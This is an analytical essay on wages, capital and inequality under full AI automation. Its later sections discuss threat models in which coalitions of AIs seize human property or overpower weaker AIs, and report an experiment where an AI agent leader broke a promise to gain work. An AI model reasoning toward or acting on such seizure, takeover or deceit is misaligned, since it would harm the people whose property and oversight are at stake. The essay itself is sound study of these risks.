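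### Why land matters so much

Wages do worse in Korinek and Suh's model when they add something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If its owners receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years people earn no more than machines do, even though some tasks can still be done only by people. But wages grow without limit in a version where AI automates research and improves technology ever faster. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur, but they don't model them together.

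Restrepo, whose model ties wages to the cost of the computing power that would replace a worker, argues that AI can't make workers as a group poorer than they were before automation. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as they did before, they would produce as much as they used to. If workers elsewhere earned less than that, moving more people into the zone would raise total output, and in an efficient market somebody would already have done it. So wages outside the zone must be at least as high as they were before automation.

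This works only if no inputs besides computing power and human skill are scarce. The people in the zone need fields and fuel, and if AI firms will pay more for the fields than the whole harvest is worth, the zone can't afford to farm. Restrepo acknowledges this, but he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He also points out that wages and rents combined would still rise, though workers who own no land might not benefit.

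In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain that workers would benefit. They doubt that output would keep growing in step with labour and computing power if, for example, rare earth minerals ran short. They also question the comparison with an economy that has no automation. Today's workers already earn more because of machines, so full automation could leave them better off than workers without machines but worse off than they are now.

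### A field of wheat or a field of solar panels

A rough calculation indicates how close AI is to outbidding people for the land that feeds them. An adult eats about 2,400 kilocalories a day, or a steady 116 watts. At about the world average wheat yield of 3.5 tonnes per hectare a year, growing that much food takes roughly 740 square metres, or nearly three tennis courts.

If solar panels on that land produced an average of 10 watts per square metre over day and night, they would supply 7.4 kilowatts, more than 60 times the energy in the wheat. Assuming each kilowatt runs AI chips and their cooling at 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which is very roughly what current chips achieve, the panels could power 7.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second. The field could therefore feed one person or run computers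 with between 0.7% and 74% of a brain's capacity. The table shows how this changes as chips need less energy.

| Calculations per kilowatt | Brains' worth of computing at 10¹⁸ per brain | Brains' worth of computing at 10¹⁶ per brain |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| 10 times as many | 0.07 | 7 |
| 100 times as many | 0.7 | 70 |
| 1,000 times as many | 7 | 700 |

Chips can also run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Counting those extra hours, the computers already beat the person on the lower estimate of what a brain does. On the higher estimate, chips would have to become over 30 times as efficient to match the person.

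Better software would have the same effect as better chips. Thompson and colleagues report that from 2014 to 2023 improved algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power, and that more efficient hardware contributed a further factor of 45. They expect hardware gains to slow as chip components approach the size of atoms.

Solar panels can stand in deserts where wheat won't grow, and chips cost much more than the land that powers them, so these figures don't mean that data centres are about to replace wheat fields. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to own and run enough chips for 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A brain's worth of computing then costs between $10 and $1,000 an hour, and in Restrepo's model that cost limits the wage. Someone who needs $30,000 a year from full-time work must earn $15 an hour. If hardware improved by another factor of 45, the limit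 would drop to between 22 cents and $22.

The range is enormous, and counting calculations is a crude way to compare a brain with a computer. An AI may draft a contract with far less computing than a lawyer's brain uses, yet be unable to fold a shirt. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for many of these jobs for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. So wages could stay above subsistence long after machines can do all the work, but only if machines stayed expensive.

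### Work that people want from people

Buyers sometimes care who does the work, although the models so far mostly assume they don't. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay to see. Spectators wouldn't accept a motorcycle in the Olympic 100 metres, even though it is faster than any sprinter.

Restrepo is less sure that this protects caring jobs. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI had the skills of the world's best therapists, knew its patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He thinks that, with enough computing power, AI could make up for the missing human touch. The cost of that computing might still keep people in such work for a long time, but it would also limit what they earned.

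Even a small demand for human work could support good wages in a very rich economy. If output grew twentyfold and people spent only 5% of it on human-made services, workers would together earn as much as the entire economy produces today. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a paper from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that labour's share of income will probably approach zero eventually, but takes no position on whether wages will rise in absolute terms. It also warns that a few top entertainers could receive most of the remaining labour income. A recording of one singer can reach a billion listeners, so a few singers could meet the demand for human singing. Waiters and nurses can each look after only a few people at a time, so their work offers ordinary workers better prospects if customers still prefer humans.

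Law could also keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society may leave to humans even after machines can do them "nostalgic jobs", and their examples include priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing. But it may be hard to justify keeping human judges if AI judges are demonstrably fairer, and robot priests might become difficult to tell from human ones.

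They also simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, it doesn't have to intervene until year 14, and from then on wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The slowdown reduces output only a little at first, but eventually almost all of the output the economy could have had is lost. A country that chose this policy would be supporting wages by forgoing wealth that it could have taxed and shared out, and it would be under growing pressure to stop.

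### Cheaper goods

A low wage is easier to live on if prices fall too. Someone who needs $30,000 a year might spend $20,000 of it on things that AI could make and $10,000 on rent. If AI cuts the price of those things by 90%, the same life costs $12,000, which a full-time job at $6 an hour would cover. If rent then triples because richer buyers want the land, the total rises to $32,000 and the person is worse off than before.

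Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with one good that automation makes cheap and another in fixed supply. Automation raises the income of the scarce good's owners only if people spend less, in real terms, on the automated good. If clothes become almost free and people still want only so many, they use the money they save to bid for housing. If they instead buy so many more clothes that they spend more on them overall, they have less left to bid for housing. A low-paid worker may therefore still be unable to afford a home even when clothes cost almost nothing.

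In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but still leave most people vastly better off. They expect this partly because goods would be cheaper and better, and partly because people would have income from investments and other sources besides work. Someone with only a wage would benefit from the lower prices but lack that other income, and would still have to pay rent.

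## Could people live on what they own?

If machines do all the work, the income that once went to wages goes to the owners of machines, companies and land, so automation could make shareholders rich while ruining workers. Even if AIs left people's property alone, people could live on it, "pure rentiers" as Assadi put it to Filan, only if they owned enough at the start and their wealth kept up with the prices of what they need.

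With higher returns, people could live on less property. An income of $30,000 a year takes $750,000 of property at a 4% return, but only $100,000 at 30%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used 30% as an example of what investments might earn in an AI economy when he interviewed Trammell and the economist Alex Imas in 2026. Trammell thought that machines productive enough to automate a lot of work would probably also bring high interest rates or much cheaper goods, so even small savings would "save a lot of people".

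### Hammers and hands

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income and earn better returns on their savings. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an economy run by AI.

In their view, capital and labour have so far been complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer. So when the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and the workers who swung them earned more.

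Suppose the rich own $10 trillion of capital, which earns 10% ($1 trillion) a year, and then double their capital. If the extra machines stand idle for lack of workers and the return falls to 4%, the owners' income drops to $800 billion. If the machines need few workers and the return falls only to 9%, their income rises to $1.8 trillion. Trammell and Patel believe that history has resembled the case with idle machines. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the United States does not easily replace labour. Most inventions also save labour, as one would expect if firms are short of it.

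Full automation would remove this limit. A robot that needs no worker stays useful however many other robots there are, so the share of income that goes to owners would approach 100%. Trammell and Patel work out what would follow if AI made growth depend on capital alone. They make no claim about when this will happen, and they leave aside most of AI's other effects.

If people lived on what they owned, incomes would be extremely unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's property earned the same return, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel suggest it could reach 0.95, because the poor own less of the capital that would gain most.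 The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Inequality might then stay at that level. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers, earn the same return and so keep the same share of wealth. But equal returns keep shares fixed only if people also save at the same rate. Trammell and Patel expect the most patient savers to own a growing share of wealth, with no rise in wages to slow the trend.

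### A larger fortune and a smaller share

Those patient savers might be AIs. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it funny that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts, but not AIs, as future owners of capital. If AIs can own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it, even if everyone respects human property.

Suppose people own 90% of all wealth, AIs own 10%, and both earn 30% a year. People spend half of their returns and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 15% a year. The AIs reinvest 95%, so theirs grows by 28.5%. After 50 years people are about 1,080 times as rich as they were, and the AIs are about 279,000 times as rich.

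| Year | Human wealth, as a multiple of the start | Human share of all wealth | Land people could buy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 4 | 75% | 83% |
| 20 | 16 | 49% | 55% |
| 30 | 66 | 24% | 27% |
| 40 | 268 | 10% | 11% |
| 50 | 1,084 | 3% | 4% |

The last column assumes that nobody can make more land and that its price rises in proportion to total wealth. A family that starts with $100,000 could buy five plots at $20,000 each. After 50 years it has $108 million and spends about $16 million a year, but a plot then costs $577 million.

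These results depend heavily on how much people save. If people reinvested 80% of their returns, they would still own about 60% of all wealth after 50 years. Rich people could do that easily, but poor people couldn't. Someone who needs $30,000 a year and reinvests half of a 30% return must own $200,000. To reinvest 95%, as the AIs do, that person must own $2 million.

Slower growth would also protect people's share. With the same habits and a return of 4%, people would still own 79% of all wealth after 50 years, though they would be only 2.7 times as rich as at the start.

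They also lose ground by investing cautiously. If a yearly bet either triples the stake or loses it, with even odds, someone who stakes everything each time gets the best result on average but sooner or later goes bust. Someone who stakes a quarter of their wealth each time can expect it to grow by about 6% a year in the long run, the best rate for any fixed fraction. Investors call this way of choosing the stake the Kelly rule. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest in roughly this way eventually own almost everything. A rentier who could go hungry after a few bad years has good reason to stake less, and would fall behind as a result.

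A 30% return may also be worth less than it seems. Trammell told Patel that one robot might be able to turn into 100 within a year, which would be a huge return measured in robots. But if the price of robots fell just as fast, their owner could buy no more of anything else than before. The family with $108 million could certainly buy a lot of what robots make, but it is much less certain that they could buy a lot of what robots can't make.

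### Plenty of robots, few beaches

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, doubts in *AI and the Human Condition* that people should care who owns the robots if robots have already met every material desire. He thinks the remaining problem would mostly be the discomfort of knowing that someone else has more. He also finds it implausible that AI so capable would stay under human control and the property laws of 2025, and he expects people to keep paying each other for work that they want a human to do.

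His question makes sense for clothes, medicines and films, which robots could make in almost any quantity. A family with a tiny share of the world's wealth could have more of these than it could use. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people owned galaxies, and he worries about inequality because wealth turns into power. But people would still have to buy even cheap goods, and Mowshowitz notes that anyone without enough capital could starve while prices fell and quality rose.

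Other goods stay scarce however many robots there are. Suppose a coast has 100 beachfront plots, and everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on beachfront. If people own 3% of all wealth, they get three plots, whether they are poorer than today or a thousand times richer. Robots can build better houses on those plots, but they can't make more beachfront. The same goes for any mineral or source of energy whose supply can't grow. For these goods, people's share of wealth matters more than its amount, so someone could own many excellent machines and still be unable to afford land for a house.

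Land and other natural resources aren't yet scarce enough for their owners to receive most of the world's income. Trammell and Patel put the owners' share at around 5% and see few signs of a rise. They presume it will approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, but that may take a long time. The first decades of full automation could therefore be comfortable for people with modest savings, and later decades much less comfortable.

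Keeping land is also safer than planning to buy it later. The 4% in the table is what people could buy with their wealth after 50 years. A family that owned a field at the start and never sold it could still grow wheat on all of it, even after land prices had risen ten-thousandfold. The family would need other income to pay any tax on the field's value, and several children would have to share the one field.

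Houses are different because they may lose value. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel infer that most of a typical house's value comes from the building and from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less. The very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they will have no use for a million family homes around Kansas City. A fall in price does no immediate harm to owners who live in their homes, because they still have shelter and pay no rent. It would hurt them if they had to sell their homes to buy food. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

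### New kinds of capital

The sums so far are based on the assumption that people's property earns as high a return as anyone else's, which may be too generous. In the Industrial Revolution, most of the growth came from factories, canals and railways, and the landowning families who had held most of the older wealth lost ground to industrialists who started with far less. AI could create new kinds of capital in the same way. To keep up, the owner of a shopping centre would have to recognise them and invest while they were still cheap.

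In an economic upheaval, a lot of the new wealth comes from firms too young to be on any stock market. People who can't predict which companies will succeed are usually advised to buy an index fund, but the fund doesn't include these firms because it holds a small piece of every large company on the stock market. If a young firm needs little outside money to grow, its founders can keep most of the firm for themselves.

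The old owners' share of total wealth then falls as some of the new wealth goes to others, which is called dilution. If newcomers get half of the new wealth each time the economy doubles, the old owners become 50% richer with each doubling but lose a quarter of their share. After ten doublings they are 58 times as rich and own less than 6% of the total. If newcomers get only a tenth of the new wealth, the old owners still have 60% after ten doublings. Ten doublings take more than 230 years at 3% annual growth but 26 years at 30%, so faster growth makes the old owners richer sooner but also dilutes their share sooner.

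Independent AIs could acquire capital even if people owned everything at first. Say an AI borrows $1 million to build a plant that it knows will be worth $1.5 million after interest and other costs. The AI will keep some of the profit if the lender knows less about the plant's prospects than it does, or has to compete with other lenders. It can then invest that profit and build up its own wealth. To keep all the capital, people would have to prevent this in every deal or bar AIs from owning anything.

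*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues the opposite, that full automation would entrench whoever is rich when it arrives. Talent is hard to buy today, because exceptional engineers are rare and hard to identify, and many of them care more about a mission than about pay. Jeff Bezos was worth $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. It had much more money than SpaceX for most of its history, yet SpaceX left it far behind. After full automation, anyone with enough chips could copy an AI that is a brilliant engineer. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies run by AIs without finding any human founders. Newcomers without money would then have no way to beat the people who have it.

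Which of these forecasts is right depends a good deal on whether AIs can own property. If they can't, anyone with money can hire the kind of talent that once let newcomers overtake the rich, so old fortunes are fairly safe. If they can, the AIs themselves are the newcomers, and they can keep a founder's stake in whatever they build. Assadi hopes that property rights would give AIs a reason to respect human wealth, but the same rights would also dilute that wealth faster. Barring AIs from ownership, however, would mainly protect people who already have a lot. Someone with a few thousand dollars would gain little and would still have lost the chance to get rich by talent.

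### Shares that savers can't buy or judge

Ordinary savers may not be able to buy the best investments. When Trammell and Patel wrote in December 2025, the sultan of Oman could invest in Elon Musk's AI company xAI, but an American could not directly buy its shares through a workplace pension account. They report that privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. One explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess and that the firm would rather not disclose. Extreme inequality could keep even more firms private, because a company has little reason to pay for a stock market listing if small savers have hardly any money to invest.

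A small gap in returns can substantially reduce the human share over time. Suppose people in the earlier example saved as much as the AIs, but earned 25% on the companies open to them while the AIs earned 30%. After 50 years, the human share would fall from 90% to 58%.

By 2026 Trammell was less worried than this implies. He told Patel that privately held companies made up well under 20% of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to list their shares before long. AI might also reduce the cost of the disclosures required of listed companies. Patel thought small savers might have had a brief golden age that began with the invention of index funds and ended about five years ago.

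Imas thought the answer depended on who would profit from AI. Everyone needs electricity, but most of the benefit went to the people and businesses that used it rather than the companies that sold it. With social media, much of the profit went to the platforms. If AI turns out like electricity, a saver who owns a little of every listed company will do well even without owning any AI firm. If it turns out like social media, the same saver could miss most of the gains.

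Even savers who hold the right shares may not be able to tell if they are being cheated. Managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers could make thousands of decisions in the time it takes a person to read one report. A company could use its profits to hire its largest investors on enormous salaries and pay no dividend, or sell itself cheaply to a firm in which those investors have a stake. The law protects small shareholders against the cruder forms of these schemes, but the shareholders have to notice and prove them. That gets harder if AI can forge convincing accounts, news reports and letters from the bank.

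People could hire AIs to check for them. Trammell and Patel expect that people who spend the same amount on advice will eventually get equally good advice, but small savers can't spend as much. A $10,000 audit costs 10% of a $100,000 portfolio and 0.001% of a $1 billion one. So the assumption that everyone would earn the same return is hard to believe, although cheap AI advice could narrow the gap in returns.

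### People who own almost nothing

High returns on property don't help people who own none. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares, directly or through a fund. Ownership of shares in listed companies was even more unequal in 2023.

| American households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock they owned in 2023 |
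|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

Trammell and Patel say that wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every time and place on record. The problem is therefore not limited to the United States, although that country is more unequal than other rich ones.

At present someone without property can acquire it by saving from their wages. They could no longer do this if wages didn't cover the cost of living. This would especially affect the young, since a child born into a fully automated economy would own only what someone gave them. Parents with $400,000 and four children could leave each child $100,000, which is enough to live on at a 30% return but not at 4%. If the parents lived to 120, the children might be old before they inherited it. A man who gambles away his savings today can also get a job and start again, but Trammell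 and Patel think that in an automated economy neither he nor his heirs would ever recover.

Poor countries would be in much the same position. On average they have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, largely by importing machines and methods that made their plentiful labour more productive. Once labour was no longer needed, they could not catch up this way, and each country's income per person would roughly follow the capital it started with. Oil and minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources account for only a small part of world income, and foreigners own about half of those in South Africa. Patel doubted that Nigeria owned much of Anthropic or of SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips for AI. Trammell thought that poor countries should start buying shares in the world's companies now, while their people can still earn the money.

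## Why would AIs leave human property alone?

People can live off shares and land only while companies pay dividends to owners who do no work and courts uphold those owners' titles. AIs that did all the work could probably stop both. Assadi argues that they would have a selfish reason not to, even if they cared nothing for people and had no use for human labour.

### The fear of being next

Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each person in the other 49 states. Those states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war over it. Guive Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because the theft would show everyone else that they could be next. People in Montana, for example, would stop building things that others might seize, and the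 thieves would find less to buy with their trillion dollars.

On this account, secure property is a focal point, a rule that parties converge on because each expects the others to follow it. Owners don't have to like each other, trade with each other or be equally strong. Assadi doesn't think the rule comes from human nature, and notes that hunter-gatherers often make a skilled hunter share his kill and may ridicule, shun or finally murder one who refuses. Large economies protect property because they work badly without it, and he expects an economy of AIs to protect it for the same reason.

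Suppose AIs own shares, land and savings, and some of them propose to seize everything that people own. Any other AI that isn't sure its own property would be safe afterwards will value its savings less and invest less, so it has a reason to oppose the plan even if people are no use to it. Assadi thinks this would restrain even an AI that wanted only paperclips, because it could earn money and buy them, whereas a revolution might fail. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's (2026) argument, his doesn't depend on AIs wanting human workers.

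This argument works only if AIs have something to lose and the existing property rule is hard to replace. Assadi considers three replacements: property rights for a single superintelligence, for whichever AIs are superhumanly good at acting together, or for AIs but not people. If AIs could easily adopt one of these, they could rob people and still trust each other.

### Russia from 1918 to 1921

Assadi's main evidence that mass expropriation ruins an economy is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took peasants' crops and suppressed private trade. Lenin expected Russia to be the greatest state in the world within six months. In his interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (episode *48*), Assadi says industrial output instead fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost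 60% of their people.

Economic historians confirm that the collapse was enormous. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstruct Russia's national income from 1913 to 1928 and find that the First World War and the civil war together did deep and lasting economic damage. Because they estimate national income as a whole, their work supports the scale of Assadi's figures but not each figure separately. They also find that the economy did somewhat better in the world war, and correspondingly worse in the civil war, than earlier scholars believed. *Russia's Real National Income* (Harrison and Markevich 2010), an earlier summary of the project, draws the same conclusion about War Communism. This supports Assadi's case a little, since less of the collapse came before the Bolsheviks took power. But the confiscations and the civil war happened at the same time,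 so we can't attribute the whole fall to the confiscations.

A bigger difficulty in applying the case to AI is that the Bolsheviks robbed the people who were doing the work, and a peasant who expects to lose his grain plants less of it. In Assadi's future, people produce nothing, so robbing them would not directly reduce output. Output would fall only if the robbery made the AIs that do the work fear for their own property. Russia is good evidence of what happens when producers lose confidence, but it doesn't show whether AIs would lose confidence after seeing humans, who are very unlike them, get robbed.

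### Owners who produce nothing

Filan focuses on how much humans would differ from AIs. An Alaskan works, may own a gun and resembles other Americans, so a Montanan can easily imagine being in the Alaskan's position. The people of 2100 would resemble AIs much less than Alaskans resemble Montanans. AIs could decide that only owners who do nothing useful lose their property, in which case a working AI might see little risk to its own.

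Assadi replies by imagining three grades of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. The A AIs have jobs now, but better AIs will probably make them obsolete too, and they will then live on their savings, as people do. If they help establish that the strong may rob the useless, they risk being robbed later themselves.

The reply assumes that AIs expect to become obsolete. Assadi noted that they might keep getting upgrades instead, but asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answered that engineers can design an AI to be easy to improve, whereas nobody designed the brain that way. AIs might also stop becoming obsolete if progress ended one day. Assadi thought that was far off, and said that changing fashions could put an AI out of work even then, just as the best maker of a rubber wristband has no buyers once children lose interest in it. Assadi's reply is weaker for an AI that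 could leave its savings to a better successor with the same aims, because such an AI would never have to live as an idle owner and so has less reason to protect idle owners.

Filan also pointed out that people go on eating pork, even though they could already reason that if they kill weaker creatures for food, stronger AIs may one day do the same to them. Assadi answered that pigs don't spare other animals, so people break no mutual agreement by killing them. He added that most people have never thought about stronger successors, while AIs would know for certain that better AIs were coming. But people who work on AI risk have thought about stronger successors for years, and Filan's impression is that most of them still eat meat.

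### Strikes and copies

Some AIs might be so capable that they could take human property without fearing that their own would be taken next. Filan imagines a group of these AIs doing 60% of all work, while weaker AIs do the other 40% and people do none. Assadi thinks the strongest AIs would still hesitate to rob people, because the weaker ones might strike or ask for more pay after seeing it happen.

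Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year and the weaker AIs earn 40 of them. If the strongest AIs steal human property and the weaker AIs respond by demanding a tenth more, the strongest AIs lose 4 units a year. The theft is then worthwhile only if the property yields more than 4 units a year.

Filan answers that the strongest AIs could rob the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. A human conqueror can take Alaska's land but can't fill it with copies of himself, so conquest may tempt AIs more than it tempts people. Assadi points out that computers are easier to destroy than land, so weaker AIs that saw an attack coming could wreck their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. Filan thinks owners of very valuable computers would learn to protect them better, but both agree that the question is open.

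Assadi also replied that small models may always be the better choice for simple, repetitive work because they are cheaper to run than large ones. If the strongest AIs robbed the small ones, they would have to build replacements, and those new AIs would want to know what had happened to the earlier ones. This protects weaker AIs that do useful work, but it protects people only if those AIs see an attack on people as a threat to themselves.

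### A property system without people

Many critics think Assadi is wrong about the basis of property. In their view, owners keep their property because they, or a state on their side, can use force against anyone who takes it, and a title deed is only an entry in a government database. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. The same reasoning applies to people who control AIs. If a chief executive had an AI that obeyed only him and could overpower everyone else, he would be unlikely to resign just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him.

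These critics can accept that AIs would want property rights among themselves. Powerful AIs might keep agreements with each other for the same reason countries keep treaties, which is that war is so destructive. But people would not be parties to those agreements, just as dogs that mark their territory are not parties to human contracts. An AI might also obey the letter of property law but persuade people to sign away everything they own.

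Biologists' game of hawks and doves helps show where the two sides disagree. Two animals want a prize worth 10. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury that costs it 30, so each loses 10 on average. If both instead follow the rule that whoever arrived first keeps the prize, the first gets 10 and the other gets nothing, so an animal that is first half the time averages 5. Respect for possession can therefore arise without police. But if one animal always wins and never gets hurt, it gets 10 by fighting and nothing by giving way. It has no reason to follow the rule unless third parties would punish it for breaking it, and Assadi relies on them to do so.

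Assadi uses the example of a man selling ice cream on a beach to argue that property rights do protect the weak. The man doesn't understand Amazon's software or corporate structure and could never fight the company, yet Amazon leaves his cart alone. Assadi thinks this is because the man and Amazon grew up in the same legal system, and that people could stay in the simple part of an economy even if they couldn't follow the advanced part. But the example fits the critics' theory as well as it fits his, because the police would side with the ice cream seller. In an economy run by AIs, the police would probably be AIs too.

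### What a seizure would gain and cost

Losing trust would deter AIs from seizing human property only if it destroyed more of their wealth than the theft added. Suppose a coalition of AIs holds 60% of all wealth, people hold 30% and other AIs hold 10%. Seizing the human share would increase the coalition's wealth by half, so it would end up poorer only if the loss of trust destroyed more than half of what it originally held. Such losses could come from lenders disappearing, suppliers demanding payment in advance and every factory needing guards. If people held just 1% and the coalition still held 60%, a loss of about 1.7% would be enough to deter it.

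| Human share of all wealth | Loss that would deter a coalition with 60% |
|---|---|
| 30% | more than 50% |
| 10% | more than 17% |
| 3% | more than 5% |
| 1% | more than 1.7% |

People are therefore safer from this kind of theft when they own a smaller share of all wealth. The dilution that makes beachfront unaffordable for them also leaves AIs with less to gain by robbing them. The danger is greatest if AIs can overpower people while people still own nearly everything. A coalition with 10% of all wealth that seized the other 90% would end up richer even if it lost its original 10%.

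This calculation assumes that distrust damages only what the coalition already owned. If it damages the stolen property equally, a loss of one-third is enough to deter the theft of a 30% share, and the loss needed to deter the theft of a 1% share hardly changes.

Whether an AI gains from theft also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose wealth grows by 30% a year, and stealing permanently cuts the coalition's growth to 29%. If the coalition stole a 30% share, it would be richer for about 52 years than if it had stolen nothing, and poorer after that. If it stole a 1% share, it would be poorer after a little over two years. An AI that plans for centuries would steal neither share, while one that expects to be replaced next year might steal either.

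Above all, the size of the loss depends on what the other AIs conclude, which the calculation doesn't estimate. The loss could be huge if they decide that the thieves will rob anyone, but less than 1.7% if they decide that only people are at risk. In that case, people would not be safe even with a tiny share. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the theft fails, the damage people could do in resisting, and any concern AIs might have for people or for the law.

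### Taking only a part

Most of this argument is about AIs taking everything, but people who live on property could be ruined by losing much less. Someone who gets $30,000 a year from $750,000 of property would get $24,000 after losing a fifth of it. Filan asked Assadi whether people might lose a tenth of their property in a war, even if they didn't go extinct. Assadi thought this much more likely if AIs had no property rights. He granted that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational, citing Thomas Jefferson's plans for Native American land as an example without calling them just.

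He forecasts many states with different mixtures of people and AIs. These states would still have wars and revolutions, and some people would lose their property. He puts the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are personal guesses, and they exclude the chance that people survive but lose enough property to become poor.

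A partial seizure also doesn't have to look like theft. Suppose a family grows $4,000 of wheat a year on a field worth $100,000, and an AI could earn $30,000 a year from the same land. A yearly tax of 5% of land value would take $5,000 from whoever owns the field. The AI could easily pay that, but the family would have to sell. Because the tax treats all owners alike, no profitable AI would see it as a sign that its own property would be taken next. Less productive AIs might oppose the tax for fear of losing their land, but most AIs could comfortably afford it, so a fear of open robbery would not give them a reason to stop it.

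### How well AIs could act together

The strongest AIs would like to promise the other AIs that they will take property only from people. If the others believed this, stealing from people would barely reduce their trust in the strongest AIs. Assadi's argument relies on the strongest AIs being unable to make this promise credible. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot guarantee that it will keep its promise.

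Some writers expect AIs to show that they will keep their agreements by sharing their source code with each other. Assadi doubts that this would be enough, because a neural network's behaviour is hard to predict from the numbers that make it up, even for the network itself. AIs could also jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, which he calls a treaty bot. But one side might hide a flaw in it, and a less sophisticated side might not be able to inspect it. Hidden information is also a problem, because an AI may be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing its plans.

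Filan thought it would be a strange coincidence if people had already discovered every great advance in cooperation. AIs might, for instance, run accurate simulations of each other to see who would cheat. Assadi replied that, for any given advance, some useful AIs would probably lack it and would worry about those that had it. This reply works if AIs vary a lot. A million copies of one model might trust each other completely, so the number of AIs matters less than how many different aims they have.

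There is a little experimental evidence on how AI agents treat each other when nobody gives them a social strategy. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran 24 small simulated worlds for up to 25 days. Each had six initially identical agents that ran on GPT or DeepSeek models. An agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus 0.08 each time it called its model, and dropped out at zero. Agents could gain energy by solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. They could also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy.

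In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 gifts or loans of energy, though none in two of those worlds. Thirty-four went to agents who couldn't cover the next daily charge, and in 30 of those cases the recipient survived it. In a separate world with no paid work, agents talked and voted but gave each other nothing. When Zhang and Shang ran four worlds in which running out of energy had no consequences, they counted one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where it did.

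Letting leaders assign work made the agents less equal. In half of the main worlds, an elected leader decided who got the puzzles, and in the other half a computer assigned them at random. Leaders with this power gave themselves more of the work, and inequality was 0.085 higher in their worlds on a scale from 0 to 1. There were only six worlds of each kind, and 10 of the 400 possible ways of relabelling the worlds give a difference at least that large. One leader won votes by promising a supporter a puzzle, gave the puzzles to others, and later admitted breaking the promise.

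So AI agents can lend, make deals and cheat without instructions to do so. But the software recorded every balance and allowed only voluntary transfers, so no agent could rob another. These worlds also had no people and no class of owners who could no longer work. The experiments therefore don't test whether AIs that see such an owner robbed would fear for themselves.

### How fast AI improves

Assadi thinks robbery is most likely if people suddenly face a separate and very powerful society of AIs, as the Tasmanians faced British settlers. He expects AIs to join the economy gradually instead, because their skills are so uneven. When he wrote in January 2026, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but had trouble booking a flight. Such AIs need people to work with, and when both work in the same firms, they are less clearly two separate groups. They would be clearly separate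 again once people had no work left, so human property would be safe only if AIs by then depended thoroughly on the same courts and markets as people.

The time they would have depends largely on *r*, which in Davidson and Eth's model measures how strongly research effort improves software. Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling would take twice as long as the one before if *r* is 0.5, and about 0.7 times as long if *r* is 2.

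| *r* | Time to make software 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 500 years |
| 0.8 | about 12 years |
| 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | about 3 years |
| 2 | under 2 years |

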